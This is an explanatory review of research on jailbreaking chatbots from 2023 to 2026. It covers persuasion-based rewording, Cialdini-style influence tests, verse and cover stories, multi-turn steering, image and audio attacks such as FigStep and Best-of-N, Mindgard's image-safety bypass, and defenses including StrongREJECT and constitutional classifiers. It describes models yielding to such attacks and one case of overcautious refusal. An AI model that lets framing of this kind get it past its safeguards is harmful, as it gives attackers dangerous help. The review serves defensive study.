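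Ordinary chatbots often refuse to reword harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to do it. The 120 training examples, three for each technique, were all rewordings of a single request about making napalm, but the model could then reword requests on other subjects.

They first used it to write 33,600 prompts from 42 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but answered many of the reworded ones. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the best techniques, working more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats generally did poorly. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked well for legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotions did better, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by blocking one or two techniques.

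For the main test, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked, then tried it on 50 requests from AdvBench. They counted an answer as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the top score, as in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study. The table shows the results after three trials, alongside those for GCG and for PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another.

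| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

After ten trials, persuasion had succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. But each "trial" went through as many as 40 techniques, stopping when one worked, so ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.63% chance would produce a 92% success rate (1 − 0.9937^400 ≈ 0.92). The best techniques did much better than that in the first test, and a program can easily send 400 prompts. The result is weaker evidence of what everyday users could do, though the paper presents them as the main concern. Zeng and colleagues themselves thought few untrained people could write such prompts at scale.

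Some of the reworded requests also asked for less than the originals. In one example, the plain request was about homemade explosives, while the persuasive version asked for a high-level description of the chemistry. GPT-4's answer went beyond a high-level description, but the researchers left open whether such answers would do real harm. The same uncertainty applied to the Scots Gaelic result.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade because they understand arguments better. Their evidence is thin, because after three trials the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was one request out of 50. Claude resisted persuasion much better than either GPT model. The researchers offered Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training as a possible explanation but didn't test it, and they noted that elaborate fictional scenarios had jailbroken Claude in other studies.

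### Why filters for odd text miss persuasion

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so it does not block a well-written argument. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) measured the perplexity of several attacks using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GCG's prompts scored about 15,900, while prompts that used Zeng and colleagues' logical appeals scored about 27.

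Even harmful requests with "Sure, here's" added at the end had a perplexity of 52.5. A filter strict enough to stop the persuasive prompts would therefore stop these cruder ones first, and probably most legitimate messages too. Persuasive prompts are dangerous because of the requests they contain, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Adding random noise, which breaks GCG suffixes, doesn't help much either, because the model can still understand an argument with a few typos. Four defenses of this kind reduced the persuasion attack's success rate on GPT-4 only from 92% to between 80% and 86%.

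Zeng and colleagues had more success with defenses that dealt with the content of the message. One was a system prompt telling the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. Another gave the chatbot only a summary of each message. In the novel example, the summarizer would drop the librarian and the anxious readers and pass on a request to reveal the ending, which the chatbot already refuses. The table shows how often persuasion succeeded within ten trials, and GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of general conversation.

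| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing the message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summarizer nearly stopped the attack but made the chatbot's answers to honest users much worse, presumably because summaries leave out details those users need. The system prompt barely affected the quality of those answers, but with it GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the requests.

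Both defenses also worked on attacks they weren't designed for. The summarizer cut PAIR's success on GPT-4 from 54% to 6%, and the system prompt cut GCG's success on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation for the summarizer is that summarizing a message would also remove a gibberish suffix.

The researchers told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing and kept the rewriting model private. They warned that the printed prompts might have stopped working because of the disclosure. They also thanked two OpenAI employees, Alex Beutel and Lilian Weng, among others, for discussion or feedback. Neither the warning nor the acknowledgment shows that the work led to a particular fix.

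### The Wharton experiments

Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive requests with plain ones that also differed in length and in much of their content. In *Call Me A Jerk*, a group based at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used closer controls (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). They tested seven principles of influence set out by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers.

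The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt with similar wording. In the test of authority, for example, the user claimed in the persuasive prompt that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and in the control that an unknown man had. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times.

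Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% overall. Security Boulevard's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug, lidocaine, which is a legal anaesthetic. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Researchers used persuasion techniques to manipulate ChatGPT into breaking its own rules* (2025) reports that the famous developer's name alone raised compliance on lidocaine from 5% to 95%. The effect was weaker on the larger GPT-4o.

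For the 2026 version of *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested three models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They dropped the request for an insult and asked how to make six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant. With seven principles and two versions of each prompt, there were 252 combinations. They ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

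Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table compares the results for each principle with those for the insult in the first study.

| Principle | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
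| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

The effect was positive for every principle on every model, and statistically significant in 19 of the 21 cases, which is good evidence that changing how a request is framed can weaken refusals in models from different developers. In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Lennart Meincke says people can get past protections with basic persuasion, which is fair for borderline requests. But the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained, so the 35.3% is not a normal failure rate, and the study can't show how much persuasion would help with a request that a model almost always refuses, such as one about a biological weapon.

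Compliance also varied among the control prompts, from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the average gain from persuasion. The social-proof control, for instance, already described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses. An attacker may gain as much by making a request sound routine as by using one of Cialdini's principles.

Commitment, in which the model answered an easier chemistry question before receiving the forbidden one, had the largest effect in 2026. Psychologists would explain this in people as a wish to be consistent. The cause may be simpler in a language model, because the first answer stays in the conversation and makes another detailed chemistry answer more likely. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know why persuasion works on models, but suggest that models learn social patterns from human text and that training with human feedback then rewards agreeable answers.

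Reasoning didn't remove the effect. The models' written reasoning sometimes described the tactic, in one case as the user trying to "butter me up", but compliance still rose by an average of seven percentage points with flattery.

Persuasion raised compliance by 16 points overall in 2026, compared with nearly 39 in 2025. The researchers attribute the smaller increase partly to the newer models and partly to the insult having been an easy request. The insult can't explain much of the difference, since compliance on lidocaine alone had risen by 38 points. Newer models probably resist persuasion better, but these two studies can't establish how much better, because lidocaine may also have been an easier request than the six later substances.

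OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked about the first study. According to a summary of Fast Company's *Chatbots aren't supposed to call you a jerk*, a spokesperson said that newer models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5, had enhanced safety training. Particle.news' *University of Pennsylvania Study Shows Persuasion Can Bypass ChatGPT Guardrails* reports that OpenAI also said it had retired GPT-4o mini in May and trained newer models to give "safe completions". This method trains a model to keep its answer within safe limits, instead of only choosing between full help and refusal. OpenAI did not attribute any change to the study in either reply, and it had retired GPT-4o mini two months before the study appeared.

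### Verse, cover stories and long conversations

Poetry, like persuasion, can disguise a request in readable text. Researchers in Italy used it to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. When they opened their prompts with elaborate verse and metaphor, some systems explained how to do the most damage with a hidden bomb.

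Mismatched generalization could explain this result. A model can understand a poem, but most of its examples of harmful requests were probably in prose. The article doesn't give success rates or numbers of attempts, so the 31 systems it counts could include some that answered most of the requests and others that answered only one.

Anthropic is the only developer whose spokesperson the article quotes. Paruul Maheshwary said that Claude had several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Maheshwary defended Claude's safeguards in general but did not describe any change made because of the poems. The defense is only partly reassuring, since layered safeguards often fail on the same inputs.

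A simple cover story can work too. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if users said they were testing the network's defenses. LayerX told Anthropic, but the method still worked weeks later. Anthropic may have had a good reason not to block it, because real security testers make the same request and Claude can't easily tell who is lying. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to plan a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling the task a simulation.

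Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. In July 2026, researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from findings like these, and the 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how responses were judged, what the requests were and how many attempts were made. According to the same article, Claude had blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter biology filters would probably cause more refusals like that one.

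### How outside attacks became standing tests

Developers can collect known jailbreaks and run them on each new model, though they can't anticipate every argument or poem. StrongREJECT, a test by Souly and colleagues, gave them a ready-made way to do this by measuring how useful a chatbot's answers to harmful requests are. Later versions of its code include Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack, PAIR and GCG.

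In simplified form, the score for a reply is

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero. A reply that agrees to help but stays vague might get 0.2 for specificity and 0.4 for convincingness, for a score of 0.3. A judge that only looks for refusals would count the same reply as a complete success.

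The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam used both to test seven persuasive rewordings of each AdvBench request on six open models. On Llama 3, persuasion raised the keyword-based success rate from 20.0% to 45.8%, but the average StrongREJECT score for the persuasive prompts was only 0.079. On Vicuna, the success rate was 71.7% and the score was 0.490. The two measures may combine the seven rewordings differently, but Llama 3's answers were clearly much less useful than its success rate suggests. These results agree with Souly and colleagues' main finding that many jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but yield poor answers.

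OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a page of safety results for its models, lists StrongREJECT as one of two jailbreak tests. This is clear evidence that outside research changed a developer's practice, because OpenAI names the academic work and uses it as a regular test. The listing doesn't show that OpenAI fixed any particular attack in the set. OpenAI's usual grader for harmful content also checks whether a reply broke the company's policies, which is different from checking how useful the reply would be to an attacker.

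OpenAI also changed how it trained models to refuse. In December 2024 it described *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. First, a model receives a request and the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model checks both against the rules and keeps the good examples. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules.

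A chatbot trained in this way might respond to the librarian's request by reasoning that its rule forbids revealing the ending to anyone, whatever their job. This attempt at a class-level defense should cover more variants than a list of refused prompts, because the rule also applies to arguments that weren't in the training data. But the model can still misapply the rule, especially if it has exceptions that an attacker can claim. For example, a chatbot that may help genuine security testers has to decide whether to believe a user who claims to be one. The gains from persuasion in the 2026 Wharton study also show that reasoning alone doesn't guarantee correct refusals.

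### Scores from one model generation to the next

OpenAI has changed its safety tests as its models improved, so its published results don't form one continuous series. In the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said that recent models did very well on its standard refusal test, and added a harder one. With GPT-5, it introduced another test set based on real use, which included many multi-turn conversations and on which it expected lower scores. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI called the standard tests "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show much progress.

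| OpenAI model | Type of test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | Harmful requests | About the same as o1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Difficult harmful requests | About the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber jailbreaks | 59% refused |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% refused |

Only the last two rows measure resistance to jailbreaks. The others measure how models respond to harmful requests in general. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is large, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the improvement extends to longer interactions, which should help against gradual steering. OpenAI also improved Astra's safeguards to make better use of context from a user's other conversations.

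Small score differences between model generations deserve less attention. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 Instant system card that scores for the same model can change slightly from one card to another. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low score of 0.868 on hateful content to translation requests that its policies allow the model to fulfill.

How much a model reasons can also affect safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in its products, because most people use the models that way. If reasoning about rules helps a model refuse, these tests may understate how safe it is at higher settings, and the results would be hard to compare fairly with those of an older model tested at a higher setting.

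### Robustness or familiarity with the test

A model can score well on a public jailbreak set because it resists that kind of attack or because its training covered those particular prompts. A developer need not cheat for the second to happen, since published jailbreaks spread across the web and can end up in training data. One way to separate the two is to write new prompts that use the same techniques, make them equally difficult, and compare:

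familiarity gap = refusal rate on public prompts − refusal rate on new prompts.

Suppose a model refuses 97% of public prompts. If it also refuses 95% of the new ones, most of its resistance is real, whereas a rate of only 60% would suggest that the public score mostly reflects familiarity with those prompts. A developer could run a stricter version of this test by training on 30 of the 40 persuasion techniques and testing on the other ten.

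The evidence on current models is mixed. The reworded jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test didn't yield a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, so its resistance extended beyond the published wording. But Sol did poorly on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests when scores on the company's standard safety tests were already near the maximum. These results aren't directly comparable, because a model can answer some jailbroken requests without falling to a universal jailbreak, and the standard tests covered other subjects. But they show that a near-perfect score on an old test is weak evidence of resistance to harder attacks. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) likewise describes susceptibility to jailbreaks as a persistent vulnerability despite three years of new benchmarks.

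The Wharton results support the same conclusion, since GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all yielded to forms of persuasion that psychologists had described long before. However, these are their developers' smaller models, and the flagship models may be more resistant.

Private tests reduce the problem of familiarity, because their prompts don't circulate online. But a fixed private test, like OpenAI's for Astra, can't show whether a model would refuse as often when a person adapts each message to the model's last reply.

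## Image and audio jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI began letting people send pictures to their chatbots, and OpenAI's GPT-4o later took spoken requests. Outsiders soon found that a model might comply with a request in a picture or recording that it had refused in writing. Even in 2026, a short text prompt could make ChatGPT draw violent and sexual images that OpenAI prohibits.

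### Why pixels are easier to optimize than words

A chatbot that accepts pictures usually has an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. Another component converts these into the form the language model uses for words. In many open models of 2023, the language model had learned from text alone to refuse harmful requests, before anyone attached the encoder.

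Pictures also suit gradient search better than text does. GCG has to swap whole tokens, but a program can change a pixel very slightly, and the gradient's prediction is much more reliable for small changes. The program can also change every pixel at once.

Suppose a picture has 100,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 255, and moving one value a single step in the right direction lowers the loss by 0.000002. One such change is useless. Moving every value 16 steps lowers the loss by 100,000 × 16 × 0.000002 = 3.2. If the loss started at 5.3, the chance of an agreeable opening rises from 0.5% to about 12%, and a person may barely notice that the picture has changed. (These numbers are invented, and a real program takes many small steps, computing new gradients after each.)

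Several groups tested image attacks on open models in 2023, with white-box access. Carlini, Nasr and others found that altered images jailbroke the models more effectively than optimized text did, according to *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023). Xiangyu Qi and others developed images that made models produce harmful text. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied images that made a model write a string the attacker chose, leak the rest of the conversation or answer harmful requests.

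### Altered photographs on Bard and other chatbots

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested whether altered images would transfer to commercial chatbots. For *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), they took 100 photographs and three open image encoders, and searched for the altered version of each photograph that maximized

sum over the encoders of ‖embedding of altered photo − embedding of original‖²,

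while changing no color value by more than 16 out of 255. They then asked each chatbot to describe the results. An attack succeeded only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, for instance by describing a panda's face as a woman's.

| Chatbot | Wrong main object | Image rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Microsoft Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| OpenAI GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| Baidu ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

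Bard misdescribed none of the unaltered photographs, and the other three chatbots misdescribed at most 4%. In a smaller test on 20 images, using a single encoder fooled Bard at most 5% of the time, while using all three together fooled it 20% of the time. Bing Chat rejected many images because it detected the noise in them, so it is possible to detect this kind of tampering.

The researchers' attack on Bard's filters was closer to a jailbreak than making it misdescribe a panda. Bard refused pictures that contained faces or violent, bloody or pornographic content. Altered versions of 100 violent or sexual pictures got past the filter 36% of the time. The face filter failed on 4% to 7% of sharp portraits, but on up to 38% of low-resolution ones when the researchers allowed larger changes. Like Llama Guard, the filters were vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the model they protected.

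Dong and colleagues thought the standard remedy, training a model on altered images, would be too expensive for such large models and would probably make them less accurate. They preferred cleaning each image before the model receives it. They don't mention a reply from Google and didn't repeat the test later, so the study doesn't show whether Bard's filters improved.

### Requests drawn as text

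FigStep, the attack that Gong and colleagues' paper is named after, needs no gradients. The attacker rewrites a harmful question as the title of a list, then makes an image of the title and three empty numbered items in black text on a white background. The attacker sends the image with a harmless typed request to fill in the list. For the chatbot that has to keep a novel's ending secret, the title might be "Clues that give away the murderer".

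The researchers tested 500 questions on six open models, gave each question five tries and judged every reply by hand. FigStep succeeded on 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% for the same questions typed normally. The rate for typed questions was high partly because three of the ten topics involved expert advice that the models often gave anyway. On the other seven topics, the success rate against a version of the open model MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 rose from 5.1% with typed questions to 76.9% with FigStep.

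A further test on 50 questions separated the effect of the picture from that of the unfinished list.

| Form of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Unfinished list, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Question in a picture | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Unfinished list in a picture (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

CogVLM often misunderstood messages without a picture, so its low scores for typed requests don't mean it was safe. The other two models are more informative, and on both the combination worked far better than the picture or the list alone. Inside these two models, harmless and harmful questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when drawn. That fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization.

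OpenAI had anticipated attacks that put a prohibited request in an image as text. Its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) is dated September 25, two months before the FigStep paper. The system card describes running images through a text-reading tool and scoring the extracted text for moderation, and gives a drawn question about building a bomb as an example. OpenAI also reused a check for explicit uploads from its DALL·E image generator. When it tested screenshots of requests that the model should refuse, the model and its refusal system together refused 100% of them.

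FigStep was much less effective on GPT-4V than on the open models, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the text-reading check. That is plausible, though GPT-4V's own training may have helped too. The researchers then made two variants. In one, they drew the text in almost the same color as the background. In the other, they split the harmful phrase across three pictures, each containing only a meaningless fragment, and asked the model to join them.

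| Model | Typed question | FigStep | Nearly invisible text | Split across pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 18% | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 48% | 56% | 62% |

The split version probably worked because the check scored each picture separately, while the model processed all three together. Even with a single picture, the main difficulty may have been recognizing the text as harmful rather than reading it. When the researchers built a similar check, their tool read about 89% of the original FigStep pictures correctly, but OpenAI's moderation tool classified only 30% of the extracted text as harmful, apparently because the text was just a short title above an empty list.

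Other simple defenses did little. A system prompt telling the model to look for harmful instructions in images cut FigStep's success from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and had no effect on LLaVA. Adding random noise to the images had even less effect, because the large black letters remained readable.

Gong and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before submitting their paper. The results for GPT-4o, a later model, show little sign of a fix. The split version worked slightly less often than on GPT-4V, but ordinary FigStep worked more often. OpenAI's September 2024 moderation classifier, which also checks images, could in principle catch requests written in images without a separate text-reading step, but the FigStep moderation tests used the older tool.

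### Spoken stories in ChatGPT's voice mode

In May 2024, some of the researchers who had collected 1,405 text jailbreaks tested the best of them as speech. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone running ChatGPT about 10 centimeters away. They used 30 forbidden questions, five on each of six topics, and labelled the answers by hand.

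ChatGPT answered 23.3% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, but only 3.3% when they added the old text jailbreaks. The jailbreak prompts took nearly three minutes to read out on average, and ChatGPT sometimes started answering at a pause before it had heard the question. It also gave most of these prompts a short refusal, even when the question was what one plus one makes. OpenAI's earlier safeguard against known jailbreak prompts therefore seems to have covered voice before anyone published a voice attack.

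The researchers had more success with short stories designed for speech. Each story had a setting, a character for ChatGPT to play and a plot containing the forbidden question, and the researchers delivered it in two steps. Three such stories succeeded 77.8% of the time on average. They compare this with the 3.3% for old jailbreaks, but the plain questions are a fairer baseline, and the stories still did much better than those. The rates for individual topics are imprecise, because one answer out of five changes a rate by 20 percentage points.

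This may not have been an audio attack. OpenAI's older voice mode transcribed speech, gave the text to a language model and read the answer aloud. If the app still worked that way in May 2024, GPT-4o received an ordinary text prompt. That would fit the results, in which three synthetic voices had exactly the same success rate as one another on each topic.

Shen and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* says the company put extra effort into audio because it brought new risks, and lists monitoring and enforcement among its product-level safeguards. Both statements are too general to link to the story attack.

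### Trying thousands of random variations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues used one method to attack models through text, images and audio. Their program makes random changes to a harmful request, sends it, has GPT-4o judge the answer and tries again until an attempt succeeds or it reaches a limit. For text, it scrambles letters and changes capitalization. For images, it draws the request in varying fonts, sizes, colors and positions. For audio, it changes the speed, pitch and volume and adds noise or music. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so this wasn't entirely outside research.

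The researchers used 159 harmful requests and checked every apparent success by hand. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once within 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The researchers tested GPT-4o's audio through its Realtime API, which powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, so this test covered a deployed speech model. They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, which an attacker could also do.

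Images were consistently harder to exploit than text in this study, even though the weakness in image safety was already well known. Audio was easier to exploit than text on Gemini but harder on GPT-4o, so a new input type evidently isn't always the weakest. The researchers also list many audio attacks that failed, and say that effective ones were hard to find apart from random variation.

The success rate roughly followed a power law,

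−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of tries, and a and b depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for text was 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.28. By the formula, the rate would be about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. The researchers checked such forecasts by predicting the final results from the first 1,000 tries, and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

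Success depended heavily on chance. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so blocking that prompt would achieve almost nothing. Even so, with 500 tries, varying the recording succeeded three times as often on GPT-4o as replaying the original, and nearly five times as often on Gemini.

The attack cost $9 in all for a hundred tries per request on GPT-4o, and it succeeded on about half the requests. A developer's best defense may be to monitor accounts rather than single messages, since few honest people send the same forbidden request a hundred times with different capitalization. An account monitor like the one OpenAI now describes could detect this pattern, though Hughes and colleagues didn't test one.

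### Accents, tone of voice and interruptions

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested which features of speech help attacks succeed by combining accents and languages with effects such as echo and whispering. Attacks spoken in several languages succeeded 3.1 times as often as text-only ones. The largest increase in success rate, which was not typical, was 57.25 percentage points, for a Kenyan accent with reverberation on a model called MERaLiON. People with such accents might get past safeguards by accident, as Bengali speakers could in 2023.

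*Now You Hear Me* (2026) tests the same fictional-story attack as text and as speech. On GPT-4o's Realtime API, speech raised the attack's success rate from 44.4% to 57.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 66.7% on another set. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already so easy to jailbreak with text that speech added only 2.5 points on AdvBench. The paper concludes that audio models are systematically more vulnerable to speech. That conclusion is too strong, because speech lowered the success rate on another model from 98.9% to 84.6%.

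*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) showed that changing the tone of voice, without changing the words, can make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. The attack succeeded in 15 of 95 attempts on GPT-4o (about 16%), compared with roughly 2% for control recordings of the same words. On Gemini 2.0, the rates were 21.2% and about 3%. In a small test with three human speakers, a panicked delivery succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings and a commanding one in 19.

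A developer can counter attacks that rely on tone of voice by transcribing the speech and checking the text. The panicked and calm recordings have the same transcript, so a text classifier would block both or neither. This method resembles OpenAI's check of text in pictures and would share its limits. It wouldn't help much against a spoken story whose words look harmless, and an unfamiliar accent might cause transcription errors.

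An attacker can interrupt a refusal from a voice system that listens while it talks. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) played fixed spoken prompts to four open models of this kind at different moments. On one model, PersonaPlex, an interruption after one second raised the success rate on AdvBench by 33.8 points to 40.3%. On a second set of requests, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the prompt, a half-second delay raised it by only 14.7 points. Another model became less harmful under some of the same conditions. None of the four was a commercial assistant, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are old by late-2026 standards, so the risk in today's voice products remains largely unmeasured.

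### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT's images

A jailbreak can also target the pictures a chatbot makes. Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, reported two such attacks to OpenAI in 2026. It found the first on January 1 and disclosed it on January 28, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). The attack could make ChatGPT produce sexualized images of invented and real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and still got harmful images, according to Malwarebytes's *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

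In early May, Mindgard examined a prompt that people were already sharing online to get uncanny pictures. The prompt asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo, but no photo was attached. By changing a word or two, Mindgard's researchers got images of torture, sexual violence and murdered women, though they hadn't asked for any of these subjects. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4, then the second-newest release.

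Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the instruction completely innocent. But Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* says the prompt told ChatGPT its guardrails had been lifted. An ordinary user is unlikely to write that by accident, though it is still disturbing that the model supplied the violence on its own.

OpenAI's first response to the report was an automatic reply. The company acted only after Mindgard went to the BBC, according to a July article on InternetUA that relays an account from Futurism. By June 18, the BBC had published its story, and OpenAI had said it had looked into the trend and added safeguards against this type of request. On June 19, TechCentral.ie reported in *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) that Mindgard's researchers had since said the prompt worked again after small changes. In July, Mindgard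 was still waiting for a satisfactory fix and suspected that OpenAI had added only "a pretty simple classifier".

If this account is right, OpenAI's change was a prompt block, and press attention did more than the original report to bring it about. But most of the evidence comes from Mindgard, which benefits commercially from showing that safeguards fail. Mindgard also doesn't report how many times it tried the altered prompt, so it is unclear whether the prompt produced such images nearly every time or only occasionally.

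The more serious failure was in OpenAI's check on finished images. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI's documentation describes text classifiers that screen a request before the system generates an image, and a reasoning model that examines the image before the user sees it. The text classifiers had little to detect in a request to restore a photo. But a picture of a murdered woman looks the same whatever prompt produced it, so a better check on the output would stop variants of the prompt that nobody has written yet.

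The prompt also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, though Mindgard found Grok's images more stylized and less degrading. Axios reviewed the prompt for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) and described it as relatively simple. Mindgard says it discovered the problem on June 11, reported it to SpaceXAI the next day and received an automatic response. Its timeline lists no other events before Mindgard published the finding on July 14.

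## Separate safety classifiers and organized outside testing, 2025 to 2026

Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had answered its report with a simple filter, which small changes to the prompt could get past. In January 2025, Anthropic published a more ambitious filter, meant to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons however a user worded them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how they built and tested it.

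### Training a filter from written rules

The developer starts with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics keeps the filter from blocking harmless chemistry questions too often.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers vary these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

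Anthropic trained two safety classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the user's message, and also blocks attempts to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops at the first token where

p(whole answer is harmful | answer so far) > threshold.

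Suppose a chatbot must keep a novel's murderer secret, and its answer is cut off when the classifier's estimate passes 0.5. As the chatbot writes "The person who did it was the butler", the estimate might be 0.03 after "The person", 0.30 after "did it" and 0.70 after "was the", so the answer stops before the user sees the name. A filter that checked only complete answers could also catch it, but every honest user would have to wait for the whole answer.

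### The bounty program and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company invited 405 people to a bounty program, and about 183 actively participated. They had to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten prohibited questions. Anthropic's researchers estimate that participants spent at least 3,000 hours trying, and probably closer to 4,700.

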